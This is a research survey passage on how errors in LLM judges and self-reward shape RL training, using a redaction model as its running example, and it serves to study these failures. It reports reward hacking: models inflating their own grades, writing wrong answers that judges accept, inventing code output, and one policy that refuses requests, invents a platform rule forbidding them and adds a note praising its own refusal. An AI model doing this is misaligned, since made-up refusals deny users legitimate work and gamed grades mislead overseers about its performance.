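A judge that catches only a fifth of bad outputs can still push a policy in the right direction if its errors are random. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the output is good or bad, so that all bad outputs are equally likely to pass. It is systematic if the probability also depends on something else, such as whether a person's name is also the name of a country. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) argue that the distinction reconciles most of the conflicting findings about how much judge error training can tolerate.

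### Random errors and the sign of J

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what random errors do under GRPO when the judge gives each output a reward of 1 (pass) or 0 (fail). The result depends on one number:

J = (share of good outputs that pass) − (share of bad outputs that pass)

J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that ignores quality. It is 0.21 for a judge that passes 96% of good outputs and 75% of bad ones, roughly like the lenient programming judges described earlier.

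1. On average, a good output earns a reward equal to the share of good outputs that pass, and a bad output earns the share of bad outputs that pass. The gap between them is J.
2. GRPO subtracts the group's mean from each reward, which doesn't change the gap, and divides by the standard deviation σ. The average advantage of good outputs therefore exceeds that of bad ones by J/σ.
3. Updates make outputs with higher advantages more likely. If p is the probability that the policy produces a bad output and η is the learning rate, p changes at the rate

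   dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J determines which way p moves. If J is positive, bad outputs become rarer, and judge errors only slow this down. If J is negative, bad outputs become more common until they dominate. A penalty for drifting from a reference model stops p before it reaches 0 or 1 but doesn't reverse its direction.

Rad and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems and randomly flipping the verdicts of a test suite.

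| J | Wrong programs passed | Correct programs rejected | Validation problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 12.8% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of training changed where the theory predicts. The runs lasted only 1,410 updates, so they don't show whether the noisy ones would eventually catch up.

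The two runs with a J of 0.3 suggest that wrongful passes do more harm than wrongful rejections, but the equation predicts this only while more than half of the outputs are bad, as they were in these runs. Once fewer than half are bad, σ is smaller with wrongful passes than with wrongful rejections, and the equation predicts that wrongful rejections do more harm. Random wrongful passes are therefore not necessarily the greater problem for a redactor that is usually right.

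The equation also shows why rare errors are hard to remove. Even with a perfect judge, the share of bad outputs falls more than 100 times as fast at 50% as at 1%, measured in percentage points per update. If the policy never produces a good output for some input, training has nothing to reinforce, so a redactor that leaves "Jordan" visible in every sample learns nothing about that name, however good the judge is.

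Wrongful passes do more lasting harm if a system uses the judge only to choose among finished outputs. Suppose a share g of the outputs is good, and the judge passes all of these and a share a of the bad ones. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* that, however many outputs the system can choose from, the chance of choosing a good one can't rise above

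g / (g + (1 − g) × a)

If 90% of redactions are free of leaks and the judge passes 75% of the others, at most 92.3% of the redactions it passes are free of leaks. If the judge's only errors are wrongful rejections, there is no such limit, because the system can keep drawing outputs until a good one passes. Training can exceed the limit because each update starts from a policy that the previous one slightly improved.

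### How much noise training tolerates

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, report that training is highly tolerant of verifier errors. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems, each with three tests. In the main experiment, each time the model attempted a problem, they flipped every test result for the whole group of outputs with a fixed probability. On 90 validation problems, the model's average score stayed within 1 point of the noise-free 89.0% at every tested noise rate up to 20%, and was 2.0 points lower at 30%. The uncertainty is larger than these differences. At 20% noise, the 95% interval runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better.

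Flipping every reward in a group reverses the sign of each advantage without changing its size. With a flip rate of f, the average advantage is 1 − 2f times its noise-free value, so 20% noise still leaves 60% of the signal, which explains the tolerance. This factor equals J because wrongful passes and wrongful rejections both occur at rate f.

Errors that affect outputs separately scramble the ranking within a group, and they lowered the final score more than errors that affect the whole group. The score was 88.4% without noise. At an error rate of 10%, it was 88.3% with whole-group noise, 86.3% when all the results for a single output flipped together, and 85.2% when individual test results flipped. The last two figures come from only two runs each.

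Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with a language model that predicted the test results. The policy's score peaked at 87.1% with a 30-billion-parameter judge. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 70.4% and then fell to 65.2%, while the judge's rewards kept rising. Both judges recognised more than 90% of the passing results, but the smaller one's approvals were wrong more often. Each result comes from a single run, and the two judges differed in more than their error rates. Plesner and colleagues say their artificial noise doesn't represent persistent blind spots, which are the main concern with a self-judge.

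Even random noise can harm training more than J predicts. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions in a mathematics training set. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without noise. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% of the questions had flipped rewards, even though J was then 0.4, which should only slow learning.

### Systematic errors

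The equation describes one input at a time, so a judge with a good average J can still have a J of zero or less on some inputs. Xin (2026) found a clear case in *Where the Verifier Fails*, an audit of four programs that check mathematical answers. One program passed 16% of the answers that were off by one. It passed none of these when the correct answer was below 10,000 and all of them when it was 10,000 or more, because its tolerance grew with the size of the number. For these larger numbers, a policy trained with this checker would get the same reward for an answer that is off by one as for the exact answer.

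Egashira and colleagues tested how such errors affect training. They trained two models to add and subtract decimals, a task whose answers software can check perfectly, and planted errors in the checker. The table shows the share of new problems the models solved on the first attempt.

| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
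| A random half of wrong answers pass | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| A random half of correct answers fail | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Correct answers fail if they contain a common formatting symbol | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Wrong answers pass if they are within 10% of the truth | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Any answer passes if it contains "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Any answer passes if it contains "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Systematic wrongful rejections mostly delayed learning, because the models could avoid whatever triggered them. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every correct answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to fool the language detector by inserting repetitive words. But Egashira and colleagues point out that if a checker rejects every answer in some domain, the model gets no useful signal there.

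Wrongful passes did more harm than false alarms, and how much harm they did depended on the behaviour they rewarded. Models trained with the "Certainly" error began their solutions with that word, but the solutions were mostly correct. Once nearly every answer passed, the models had little left to learn from, and progress stalled. Models trained with the "python" error wrote code and then invented its output, so the reward reinforced wrong answers and performance collapsed.

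Egashira and colleagues explain these outcomes with two measurements taken before training. They measure how often the rewarded behaviour occurs and its conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that outputs with this behaviour would receive from a perfect judge. Common behaviours with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, while rare ones usually faded.

The initial rate of wrongful passes poorly predicted the results of training. In one experiment, the researchers halved the range of wrong answers that passed, so that only overestimates or only underestimates were accepted. The checker made fewer errors at the start, but the results were worse, especially for OLMo, probably because all the errors pushed the model in the same direction. A judge that mistakes the name "Jordan" for a country also makes one-sided errors, since they all favour leaving the name visible.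 If the policy shares the misunderstanding, it will often leave the name visible from the start.

When the judge made the "python" error only half the time, neither model exploited it and training was nearly normal. Using a perfect checker at every tenth step mostly repaired the plateaus, but preventing the "python" collapse required using one at every second step.

### Natural errors in test suites

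Planted errors may be easier to exploit than those of real checkers. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied errors that occur naturally in a popular set of programming tests. The original tests, about three per problem, let some wrong programs through, the same ones every time. A later project added about 105 extra tests per problem. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 problems, using the original tests as the reward in five runs and the extra tests in five others. Zhang preregistered the main comparisons.

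After 400 updates, the original tests had inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but models trained with the extra tests scored only 0.20 points higher on new problems than models trained with the original tests (90% interval −0.42 to 0.74). The interval was well inside the preregistered margin of 1.5 points, and results were similar for two other small model families.

Faulty extra tests caused part of the apparent inflation in reward. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, and confirmed that 47.6% were wrong. The 95% interval is wide, from 36.4% to 60.5%, because these programs cluster on certain problems.

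Testing 16 programs per problem from the untrained model predicted where wrong programs would pass the tests. These wrongful passes made up 45.9% of all passes during training on the flagged problems and 2.1% on the others. Their share didn't grow during training, and the untrained models already produced most of the typical wrong outputs. Zhang concludes that the weak tests failed to correct existing errors but didn't teach the models to exploit the tests.

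This is encouraging for self-reward when all errors are about equally harmful, though it comes from small models and short runs. It is less reassuring for redaction, where an uncorrected miss is already the main harm. The interval also includes a gap of about 0.74 points. If that were a difference in the share of documents that expose a name, it would mean 74 more exposed names in every 10,000 documents. If a miss is 100 times as harmful as a needless mask, those 74 names would equal the harm of 7,400 needless masks. A self-judge may also repeat the policy's misunderstandings, which a fixed test suite would not do.

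### Errors that become training labels

In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) examined how a judge's decisions determine which errors training can correct. In their systems, a cheap model answers questions, and a stronger model checks each answer and replaces those it rejects. The cheap model can then train on the replacements. In a self-training version, it also trains on its own accepted answers as if they were correct.

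If the cheap model is wrong on a share q of questions and the judge accepts a share b of those wrong answers, the errors on a share q × b of all questions go uncorrected. For example, if the model has an error rate of 10% and the judge accepts 60% of its errors, wrong answers to 6% of all questions go uncorrected, though learning from other corrections might fix some of them. Self-training makes this worse because it uses the accepted errors as labels, which trains the model to repeat them.

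Rajput and colleagues tested the argument in a simulation with a simple classifier and a judge that approved everything in one region of the data. Without training, 33.4% of the delivered answers were wrong. Training on corrections alone reduced this to 24.9%, and self-training to 29.6%. Accepted errors cancelled about half of the improvement but didn't push the error rate above its starting point, which the researchers had thought possible. In all three cases, the judge's verdicts implied an error rate below 5%.

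The same gap appeared with real language models. When Qwen2.5-7B trained on corrections to its answers to school mathematics problems, about 3% of delivered answers were wrong according to GPT-4o-mini's verdicts, but the true figure varied between 14% and 32%. This was a single run without self-training, and the corrections made the model worse, so it can't confirm the predicted floor. It does show that a judge can miss a serious decline.

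In self-rewarding reinforcement learning, training could affect the judge more directly if the current policy is also the judge. An update that makes it more certain that "Jordan" is a country will probably make it less likely to flag that claim as an error next time. Freezing the judge prevents this, but the policy can still learn to produce errors that the frozen copy accepts. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), a frozen judge accepted 65% of a 4-billion-parameter model's wrong answers before one round of self-play and 89% after it.

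### When the judge prefers the worse redactor

These studies treat all bad outputs as equally bad. We can calculate the effect of unequal costs from the invented batch of 100,000 items used earlier, though this is not an experimental result. A miss costs 100 and a false alarm costs 1. Redactor A makes 100 misses and 1,800 false alarms, while the more cautious Redactor B makes 20 misses and 7,200 false alarms.

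Suppose the judge notices every false alarm but only a share d of the misses, and that d is the same for both redactors. The costs according to the judge are

A: 100 × 100 × d + 1,800 = 10,000d + 1,800

B: 20 × 100 × d + 7,200 = 2,000d + 7,200

The judge rates A and B equally when 8,000d = 5,400, or d = 0.675. If it detects less than 67.5% of the misses, it rates A higher, although B's true cost is 2,600 lower.

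| Share of misses noticed | Judged cost of A | Judged cost of B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 11,800 | 9,200 | B |
| 80% | 9,800 | 8,800 | B |
| 67.5% | 8,550 | 8,550 | Neither |
| 50% | 6,800 | 8,200 | A |
| 21% | 3,900 | 7,620 | A |

The ranking reverses even though this judge's errors are random and its J is positive. A positive J is enough to preserve the ranking when the only choice is between good and bad outputs. Here the policy has to accept more false alarms to avoid misses, and the judge rewards that trade too little.

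More generally, let r be the cost ratio and d the judge's detection rate, and suppose a more cautious redactor prevents m misses and adds n false alarms. The cautious redactor is better if r × m is greater than n, but the judge scores it higher only if d × r × m is greater than n. Training therefore pushes the policy to behave as if the cost ratio were d × r. If the detection rate is 21%, as in the earlier example of a judge that repeats most of the policy's errors, a ratio of 100 falls to 21, and the probability at which the policy should mask an item rises from about 1% to 4.5%.

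The effects of overlooking both kinds of error can cancel out. If the judge notices only a share e of the false alarms, the ratio becomes r × d/e, so a judge that overlooks half of each kind still ranks redactors correctly. A very high cost ratio also lets the judge overlook more misses and still rank them correctly. At a ratio of 1,000, the judge would prefer B as long as it noticed more than 6.75% of the misses.

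### Why a larger penalty may not help

As with written rules, dividing the penalty for a miss by d restores the intended ratio only if the judge overlooks misses at random. Take the earlier judge, which notices 90% of the names the redactor skipped but only 10% of those the redactor wrongly considered harmless. If the two kinds of miss are equally common, d is 50% and the penalty is set at 200. The average penalty per miss is then 180 for the first kind and 20 for the second, instead of the intended 100 for both. The policy becomes too cautious about names it might skip and remains much too careless about names it misunderstands.

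In a complete blind spot, d is zero, so no penalty helps, and the judge may penalize correct masks as false alarms. Suppose a group has eight redactions that are identical except that four mask "Jordan" and four leave it visible. The judge deducts 1 point from each of the four that mask the name and nothing from the others. The mean reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the correct redactions get an advantage of −1 and the leaking ones get +1. J for this name is −1, the worst possible value.

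GRPO also makes this error more influential as training removes the misses that the judge can detect. Suppose a group of four redactions covers every combination of masking or exposing "Jordan" and masking or exposing another name that the judge recognises. Exposing the other name loses 100 points and masking "Jordan" loses 1, so the rewards are 0, −1, −100 and −101. Their standard deviation is about 50, so masking "Jordan" lowers an output's advantage by only 0.02. Once the policy always masks the other name, the rewards differ only by the 1-point deduction, which now lowers the advantage by 2. The pressure to expose "Jordan" is then 100 times as strong, although the judge and the penalties have not changed.

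The policy may also generalise from such a punishment. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained small models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned a reward of 1, a rejected one 0, and "I don't know" 0.5. One strict judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers that Llama-3.1-8B gave about the capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire. After training, the model refused to answer 98% of the new questions of this kind that it had previously answered correctly.

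To test whether those few verdicts were the cause, Yue and Vance trained the model on a copy of another set of a judge's rejections, without the judge, and changed only the 12 verdicts. The model refused 5% of the new questions about former capitals when all 12 answers were accepted, and 90% when all were rejected. When the researchers prevented the model trained with the strict judge from saying "I don't know", it answered 94% of the refused questions correctly, so it hadn't forgotten the capitals. Overall accuracy and refusal rates didn't reveal the problem because the model refused fewer questions of other kinds.

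The effect of rewarding individual wrong answers spreads much less to new questions. A judge accepted wrong answers from the model it had trained more often than other judges did, by 34 percentage points on training questions but only 3 points on new ones. For redaction, this suggests that a judge that objects to masking a few names that are also place names could do more damage than one that overlooks scattered, unrelated misses.

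Yue and Vance also found a case where self-reward worked better than a separate judge. They rewarded each model for giving the answer most of its samples had agreed on before training, and for saying "I don't know" when the samples disagreed. On new questions, this matched training on the answer key to within 0.2 points out of 100 on average, and the models could still name about nine in ten of the former capitals they had known. Like other rewards for agreement, this one depends on the majority being right, as it was for most of those capitals.

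## Grade inflation and reward collapse

In **grade inflation**, grades rise during self-reward while the outputs stay the same or get worse. This can happen because the model learns to give itself higher grades or to write errors that its judge accepts. In **reward collapse**, the grades stop separating good outputs from bad ones, and training stalls or makes the policy worse. A redactor that seldom leaks has little room for grade inflation, but its reward can easily stop distinguishing outputs that leak from those that don't.

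### When the model sets its own reward

Grade inflation is easiest when training treats the grade as part of the output. Africa and Ting (2026) tested this in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, using Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three tasks: classifying film reviews, single-digit arithmetic and one-sentence summaries of news articles. Each run lasted 500 rounds under one of three conditions.

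- **Control:** the model only does the task, and an outside score sets the reward.
- **Honest:** the model also grades its answer from 0 to 1, but the outside score still sets the reward.
- **Selfgrade:** the model's own grade is the reward.

Inflation is the average grade minus the average outside score. On summaries it reached about 0.92 under Selfgrade and 0.55 under Honest. On film reviews it was about 0.20 under Selfgrade and close to zero or negative under Honest. Llama gave its summaries almost the top grade when their outside score was only about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control runs. Mistral still got 75% of the arithmetic right while inflating its grades, so a model can learn the task and inflate its grades at the same time.

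Grades inflated because training made an answer and its grade more probable whenever the reward exceeded a running average, and a grade of 1 earns the maximum reward whatever the answer is. A model that grades itself honestly earns less unless its answers are perfect. Africa and Ting prove that always giving the top grade is the best strategy in this setup.

The gap of 0.55 that remained under Honest is harder to interpret. Africa and Ting call it overconfidence, but their outside score for summaries was ROUGE, which counts words shared with a reference summary and is rarely near 1 even for a good one. If a model grades a decent summary 0.75 and the overlap is 0.20, it will look overconfident by 0.55. This mismatch can't explain the additional inflation under Selfgrade, because both conditions used the same scale.

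Most self-reward loops train the model on its outputs but not on the wording of its grades, and a frozen judge rules out this kind of grade inflation altogether. Training on judgments can bring it back, as the rising grades in Meta-Rewarding showed. Inflation would also return if a developer asked a redaction model how many names were still visible and rewarded it for answering "none".

### Errors that the judge believes

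Even a frozen judge can start accepting more errors. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Chenyu Zhou measured how far this can go. Qwen3-4B answered grade-school mathematics problems, judged its own answers, and trained with DPO on pairs of accepted and rejected answers. To keep the policy's accuracy low, Zhou made it answer in a format that suppressed its reasoning. Zhou then compared the final answers with an answer key that neither the policy nor the judge saw.

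On 1,319 test problems, self-play raised the judge's pass rate from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy went from 0.21 to 0.20. When Zhou used the answer key as the reward and changed nothing else, accuracy rose by about three percentage points and the judge's grades didn't inflate, so the inflation came from training against the judge. The wrong answers that the judge accepted were shorter on average, not longer or more ornate, and had a clean structure but faulty arithmetic.

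Other judges were also more likely to accept the new errors.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the model itself | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Panel of Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama, all of which must accept | 44% | 55% |

The panel was hardly stricter than Llama alone. If the three judges had erred independently, all three would have accepted 47% of the wrong answers. The 55% also comes from the most favourable of three runs, which averaged 65%. Llama's increase is much smaller than the self-judge's, so some of the inflation was specific to the judge used in training. A judge from another family therefore helps a little. But when Zhou trained the policy against the panel, the share of wrong answers that the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%, and Qwen3-14B, which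 was not used in the training, also accepted wrong answers more often.

A positive J, the pass rate of good outputs minus the pass rate of bad ones, is therefore less reassuring than it seemed. In Zhou's main experiment, the self-judge's J fell from an initial 0.31 to 0.06 because the policy had learned to write wrong answers that the judge passes.

### Making the judge answer first

Zhou first told the judge to solve each problem itself and to reject the policy's answer when unsure. The judge still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing, and passed the policy's answer only if the two matched. The share of wrong answers accepted fell to 1.2%, even though the judge could see the policy's answer the whole time. That test had only 128 problems, so 1.2% is about one accepted wrong answer, but hiding the policy's answer gave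 similar rates on the full test set.

The judge that first solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer accepted none of about 380 wrong answers when it served as the training reward. This prevented grade inflation, but the policy's accuracy in mathematics stayed flat.

Two bounds explain these results. Let a be the policy's accuracy, f the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and m the share of correct answers that it rejects. The gap between the pass rate and the accuracy is

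(1 − a) × f − a × m

which can't exceed 1 − a. In the main experiment this ceiling was 0.79, and the gap reached 0.735.

The other bound applies to a judge that settles on its own answer independently. Such a judge accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake, so

f ≤ 1 − s

where s is the judge's own accuracy on the problems that the policy got wrong. Zhou's judge solved about 93% of them, which caps wrongful passes at 7%. A judge that accepts 71.9% must therefore be letting the answer on display influence it.

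Answering first worked so well because the judge could reason and the policy couldn't. In a programming test where the policy could also reason, a 1.7-billion-parameter model wrote the programs, and Zhou selected the one the judge rated highest out of 16. Answering first reduced inflation when an 8-billion-parameter model was the judge. When the 1.7-billion-parameter model judged its own programs, answering first made inflation slightly worse, because its own solutions were mostly wrong.

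In redaction, a judge that answers first would redact the original letter before comparing its version with the policy's. This should catch names the policy skipped by accident. But if the judge also mistakes the name "Jordan" for the country, the two redactions will match and the judge will miss the leak. The bound doesn't prevent this, because s counts only the cases the policy got wrong. If a model repeats its error 79% of the time, as the medical models described earlier did, f can be as high as 79%.

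### Where inflation stays small

The ceiling of 1 − a implies that an accurate policy can't inflate its grades by much, and Zhou's other experiments support this. When the policy could reason step by step, its accuracy started at 76% to 88%, and the gap after training was only 9 to 13 percentage points. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the policy was right 89% of the time and the judge passed slightly fewer answers than were correct. Even at low accuracy, inflation appeared in only three of five runs with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge.

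The gap can be small even when the judge misses most errors. In one of the high-accuracy experiments, the gap was 8.6 points, yet the judge accepted 54% of the wrong answers. If a redactor leaks in 1% of its documents, the gap can't exceed one point, even if the judge passes all 100 leaks in a set of 10,000 documents.

The accuracy in the formula must also be measured on whatever the judge grades. If a redactor with 99% recall misses items independently and each document has 50 sensitive items, about 40% of its documents will contain a miss. A judge that gives one grade to a whole document therefore leaves far more room for inflation than you would expect from the recall.

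### Better judges and stranger tricks

A better judge may only change what the policy learns to exploit. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used the scores of a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, as their standard of quality. They trained smaller judges to reproduce those scores, then trained policies against these judges. When the judges scored without reasoning, policies eventually earned near-maximum scores from them while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. This happened at every judge size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, and larger judges only delayed it.

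Policies scored much higher when gpt-oss-120b graded them if the judge used in their training reasoned before scoring and had learned from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning. Ordinary tests of the judges wouldn't have predicted this difference. A 14-billion-parameter judge with written criteria but no reasoning agreed with gpt-oss-120b more closely than a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did (89.7 against 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement), but the policies exploited the larger judge, not the smaller one.

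In the 100 outputs the researchers inspected, the most successful policy, a Llama-3.1-8B, consistently refused the user's request, invented a platform rule that forbade it, and added a note saying that the refusal was correct. GPT-4.1, the judge on a separate benchmark, preferred this policy's creative writing to that of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. Adding warnings about the trick to gpt-oss-120b's prompt didn't help.

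Any human reader would notice these refusals at once, whereas Zhou's wrong answers looked like ordinary solutions. In redaction, software can easily catch such notes by checking that the redactor changed the text only by replacing parts of it with placeholders. This check stops the policy from adding arguments for the judge, but it doesn't help when the policy and the judge both misclassify a name.

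### Which errors spread

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, asked whether a developer can predict the first exploit before training starts. They studied 14 kinds of worthless answer, such as a lone bracket or the words "Thought process:", that some judges accept as correct even with the right answer in front of them. For each one they calculated its exposure:

exposure = outputs per training step × share of outputs containing the trick × share of those that the judge accepts

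With 256 outputs per step, a trick that appears in 4% of outputs and passes 60% of the time has an exposure of about 6, compared with 0.7 for a trick that appears in 0.3% of outputs and passes 90% of the time. The policy exploited some trick in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first trick to take hold had the highest exposure. It had the highest rate of wrongful passes in only six, so someone auditing the judge alone would have identified the wrong trick in the other six.

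The evidence comes from one 1.5-billion-parameter policy, which almost never used these tricks on its own, so Lyu and colleagues had to fine-tune it to use them. A self-judge's blind spot would require no such fine-tuning. The policy already leaves "Jordan" visible in most outputs, and the judge accepts most of those, so both factors are high from the start.

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where few outputs in a group receive a reward and GRPO gives each rewarded output a large advantage. At the start of training, this advantage was 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems with the vulnerable judges, and 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones. If a redactor's outputs pass 95% of the time, each passing output would get an advantage of about 0.2. An accepted leak would therefore spread slowly, which fits Zhou's results for accurate policies, but training wouldn't correct it.

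### When misses become rare

GRPO learns nothing from a group with equal rewards, even if every output is correct, as *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) shows. Suppose the judge passes or fails each output, and each fails independently with probability q. The chance that a group of G outputs contains both verdicts, which *DRIFT* (2026) uses to decide which problems suit GRPO, is

1 − (1 − q)^G − q^G

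If 1% of redactions contain a miss and the judge detects them all, 7.7% of groups of eight receive differing grades and are therefore useful for training. If the judge detects a tenth of the misses, it fails only 0.1% of outputs, and the share of useful groups drops to 0.8%.

| Outputs with a miss | Misses noticed | Groups of eight with contrast | Redactions per useful group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 7.7% | about 100 |
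| 1% | 50% | 3.9% | about 200 |
| 1% | 10% | 0.8% | about 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 0.08% | about 10,000 |

By comparison, *DRIFT* sets a target of at least 80% useful groups, so it reserves full-strength GRPO for problems that the policy solves between 20% and 80% of the time. A competent redactor's success rate is far above that range, and moves further from it as the redactor improves. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends logging the share of unanimous groups from the first step, because learning can stop while the other measurements still look fine.

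The table is optimistic because it assumes every document has the same chance of a miss. If the policy instead leaves "Jordan" visible in every attempt at a few letters, those misses create no contrast.

A rare failure has a large effect. A single failed output in a group of eight receives an advantage of −√7, or about −2.65. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) calculates the opposite case, a single success in a group of 16, whose advantage is 3.87, and warns that GRPO amplifies undeserved successes along with real ones. In redaction, undeserved failures could be the greater worry. Suppose 80 of 8,000 redactions contain a miss, and the judge detects a tenth of the misses and wrongly rejects 1% of the clean redactions. It then fails eight redactions that contain a miss and 79 clean ones, so about ten in every eleven failures punish a good redaction.

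If these errors are random, they will average out, but only over a great many documents. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) shows how noisy GRPO becomes when successes are so rare that an update depends on one or two outputs, and the same is true when failures are rare.

*EP-GRPO* (2026) lists several existing remedies. DAPO replaces unanimous groups by sampling again, and GRESO predicts which prompts will be uninformative and skips them. Both save computation, but a group in which the judge passes eight leaks looks the same to them as a group with no leaks, so they would discard the documents that most need correction.

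Counting needless masks in the reward would make ties less common without restoring the missing signal. In 99.2% of groups, needless masks would be the only differences the judge detects. Because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, those small differences would get the same overall weight as an exposed name in another group. A cost ratio of 100 would then matter within a group but not between groups, and most updates would reward fewer needless masks, which the policy can achieve by masking less.

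### Preference pairs that grow alike

DPO can lose its training signal too. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran the original self-rewarding loop for four rounds on Llama-3.1-8B and had GPT-4o-mini score the preferred and rejected answers. The gap between the scores shrank to a ninth of its initial size. A DPO update depends on the difference between the parameter change that would make the preferred answer more likely and the one that would make the rejected answer more likely. As the answers become more alike, these two changes nearly cancel.

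One remedy is to take the rejected answer from the initial model whenever its worst answer scores below the current model's worst. The method also trains a temporary model one step ahead and uses its best answers as the preferred ones if they score higher than the current model's best. Two rounds of this took about as much computation as four ordinary rounds and gave a win rate of 29.4% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 19.7% for the original loop.

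An older redactor could similarly supply leaks that the current one no longer produces. But the current model still grades every answer, so it would put a leak on the rejected side only if it detected the leak.

### Collapse under agreement and certainty

Rewards for agreement or certainty can fail more abruptly, because a policy can maximise them with outputs that have nothing to do with the question. *Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example whose answer is 142. A model trained on majority votes worked through the problem correctly but then gave its final answer as 0, which maximises agreement if every output gives it. A model trained to minimise entropy, a measure of its uncertainty about the next word, repeated the same text, which is easy to predict, until it reached the length limit.

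In both cases the reward quickly approached its maximum. The majority answers became slightly more accurate at first, but then their accuracy fell almost to zero. Rewards for self-certainty also collapsed, although Zhao and colleagues had seen no collapse in their runs when the certainty came from the current policy.

The most reliable remedy Zhang and colleagues found is to take the majority vote from a teacher instead of the current policy. The teacher's weights are a running average of the policy's past weights, so they change slowly, and a sudden shift by the policy to answering 0 doesn't immediately change the labels. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B-Base after training on about 14,000 mathematics problems.

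| Reward | GSM8K (easier) | MATH500 (harder) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.2% | 71.2% |
| Self-certainty | 44.8% | 68.4% |
| Majority vote of the current policy | 64.1% | 73.4% |
| Majority vote of the slow teacher | 91.9% | 77.8% |
| True answers | 85.1% | 83.6% |

Training with self-reward worked better than training with the answer key on the easier test. A permanently frozen teacher did worse in separate tests because its labels never improved. Another version, which used the votes on a rephrased question as labels for the original, was stable on one training set but collapsed on this one.

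The slow teacher prevents a sudden collapse, but its labels still come from a majority vote. A redactor that copies every document unchanged would produce perfectly consistent outputs, and so would one that masks every word. Training is probably more likely to drift toward copying, because harmless words far outnumber sensitive ones in most documents.

### Keeping the minority answer alive

Developers often try to prevent collapse by rewarding exploration. Hwang and Hwang (2026) worked out in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* how much is needed when the reward is agreement with the majority. One method gives an output a bonus of −c × log(N/G) when its answer appears N times in a group of G outputs.

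In a group of eight that has almost collapsed, seven outputs give one answer and one gives another. Each majority output receives a reward of 1 and the minority output receives 0. The minority output's bonus is larger by c × log 7, so its total is higher if c is above 1/log 7, or about 0.51. If the developer adds the bonus after GRPO has divided by the standard deviation, c must in theory be about 1.4 to keep a varied policy from collapsing.

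The test used Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 128 mathematics problems, chosen so that the model's initial majority answer was wrong on half of them. After 200 steps without a bonus, the model gave the same answer almost every time on 66% to 79% of the problems. With a bonus of c = 0.6 applied before the division, this happened on fewer than 2% of them. Applying the same bonus after the division did not prevent it.

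With the bonus, at least one of 32 samples was right 71% of the time, compared with 56% without it. But a single sample was right only 37% of the time, compared with 48% without the bonus.

Hwang and Hwang also prove, for a model of training on one problem, that exploration that treats all answers alike can't change which answer is most common. It might keep "mask Jordan" among a redactor's outputs, where a better judge could find it, but "leave Jordan" would remain the most common. It would also keep rewarding the occasional output that exposes a name the majority correctly masks. Exploration produces a few more wrong answers in mathematics, but in redaction it could produce more misses.

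### Masking everything

A redaction policy can also avoid every penalty for misses by masking the whole document. This is similar to the refusals that fooled GPT-4.1, and any judge that checks only for leaks will give it a perfect grade.

The batch of 100,000 items from earlier shows how much attention to false alarms is enough to prevent this. Masking everything causes 90,000 false alarms and no misses, while the cautious Redactor B causes 7,200 false alarms and 20 misses. Suppose the judge notices every miss but only a share e of the false alarms. At a cost ratio of 100, it prefers the fully masked documents if

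90,000e < 2,000 + 7,200e

which holds when e is below about 2.4%. That looks like an easy standard to meet. But a judge that reads only the redacted version often can't tell whether a mask covers a name or a harmless word, so its e may be close to zero. It needs to see the original as well.

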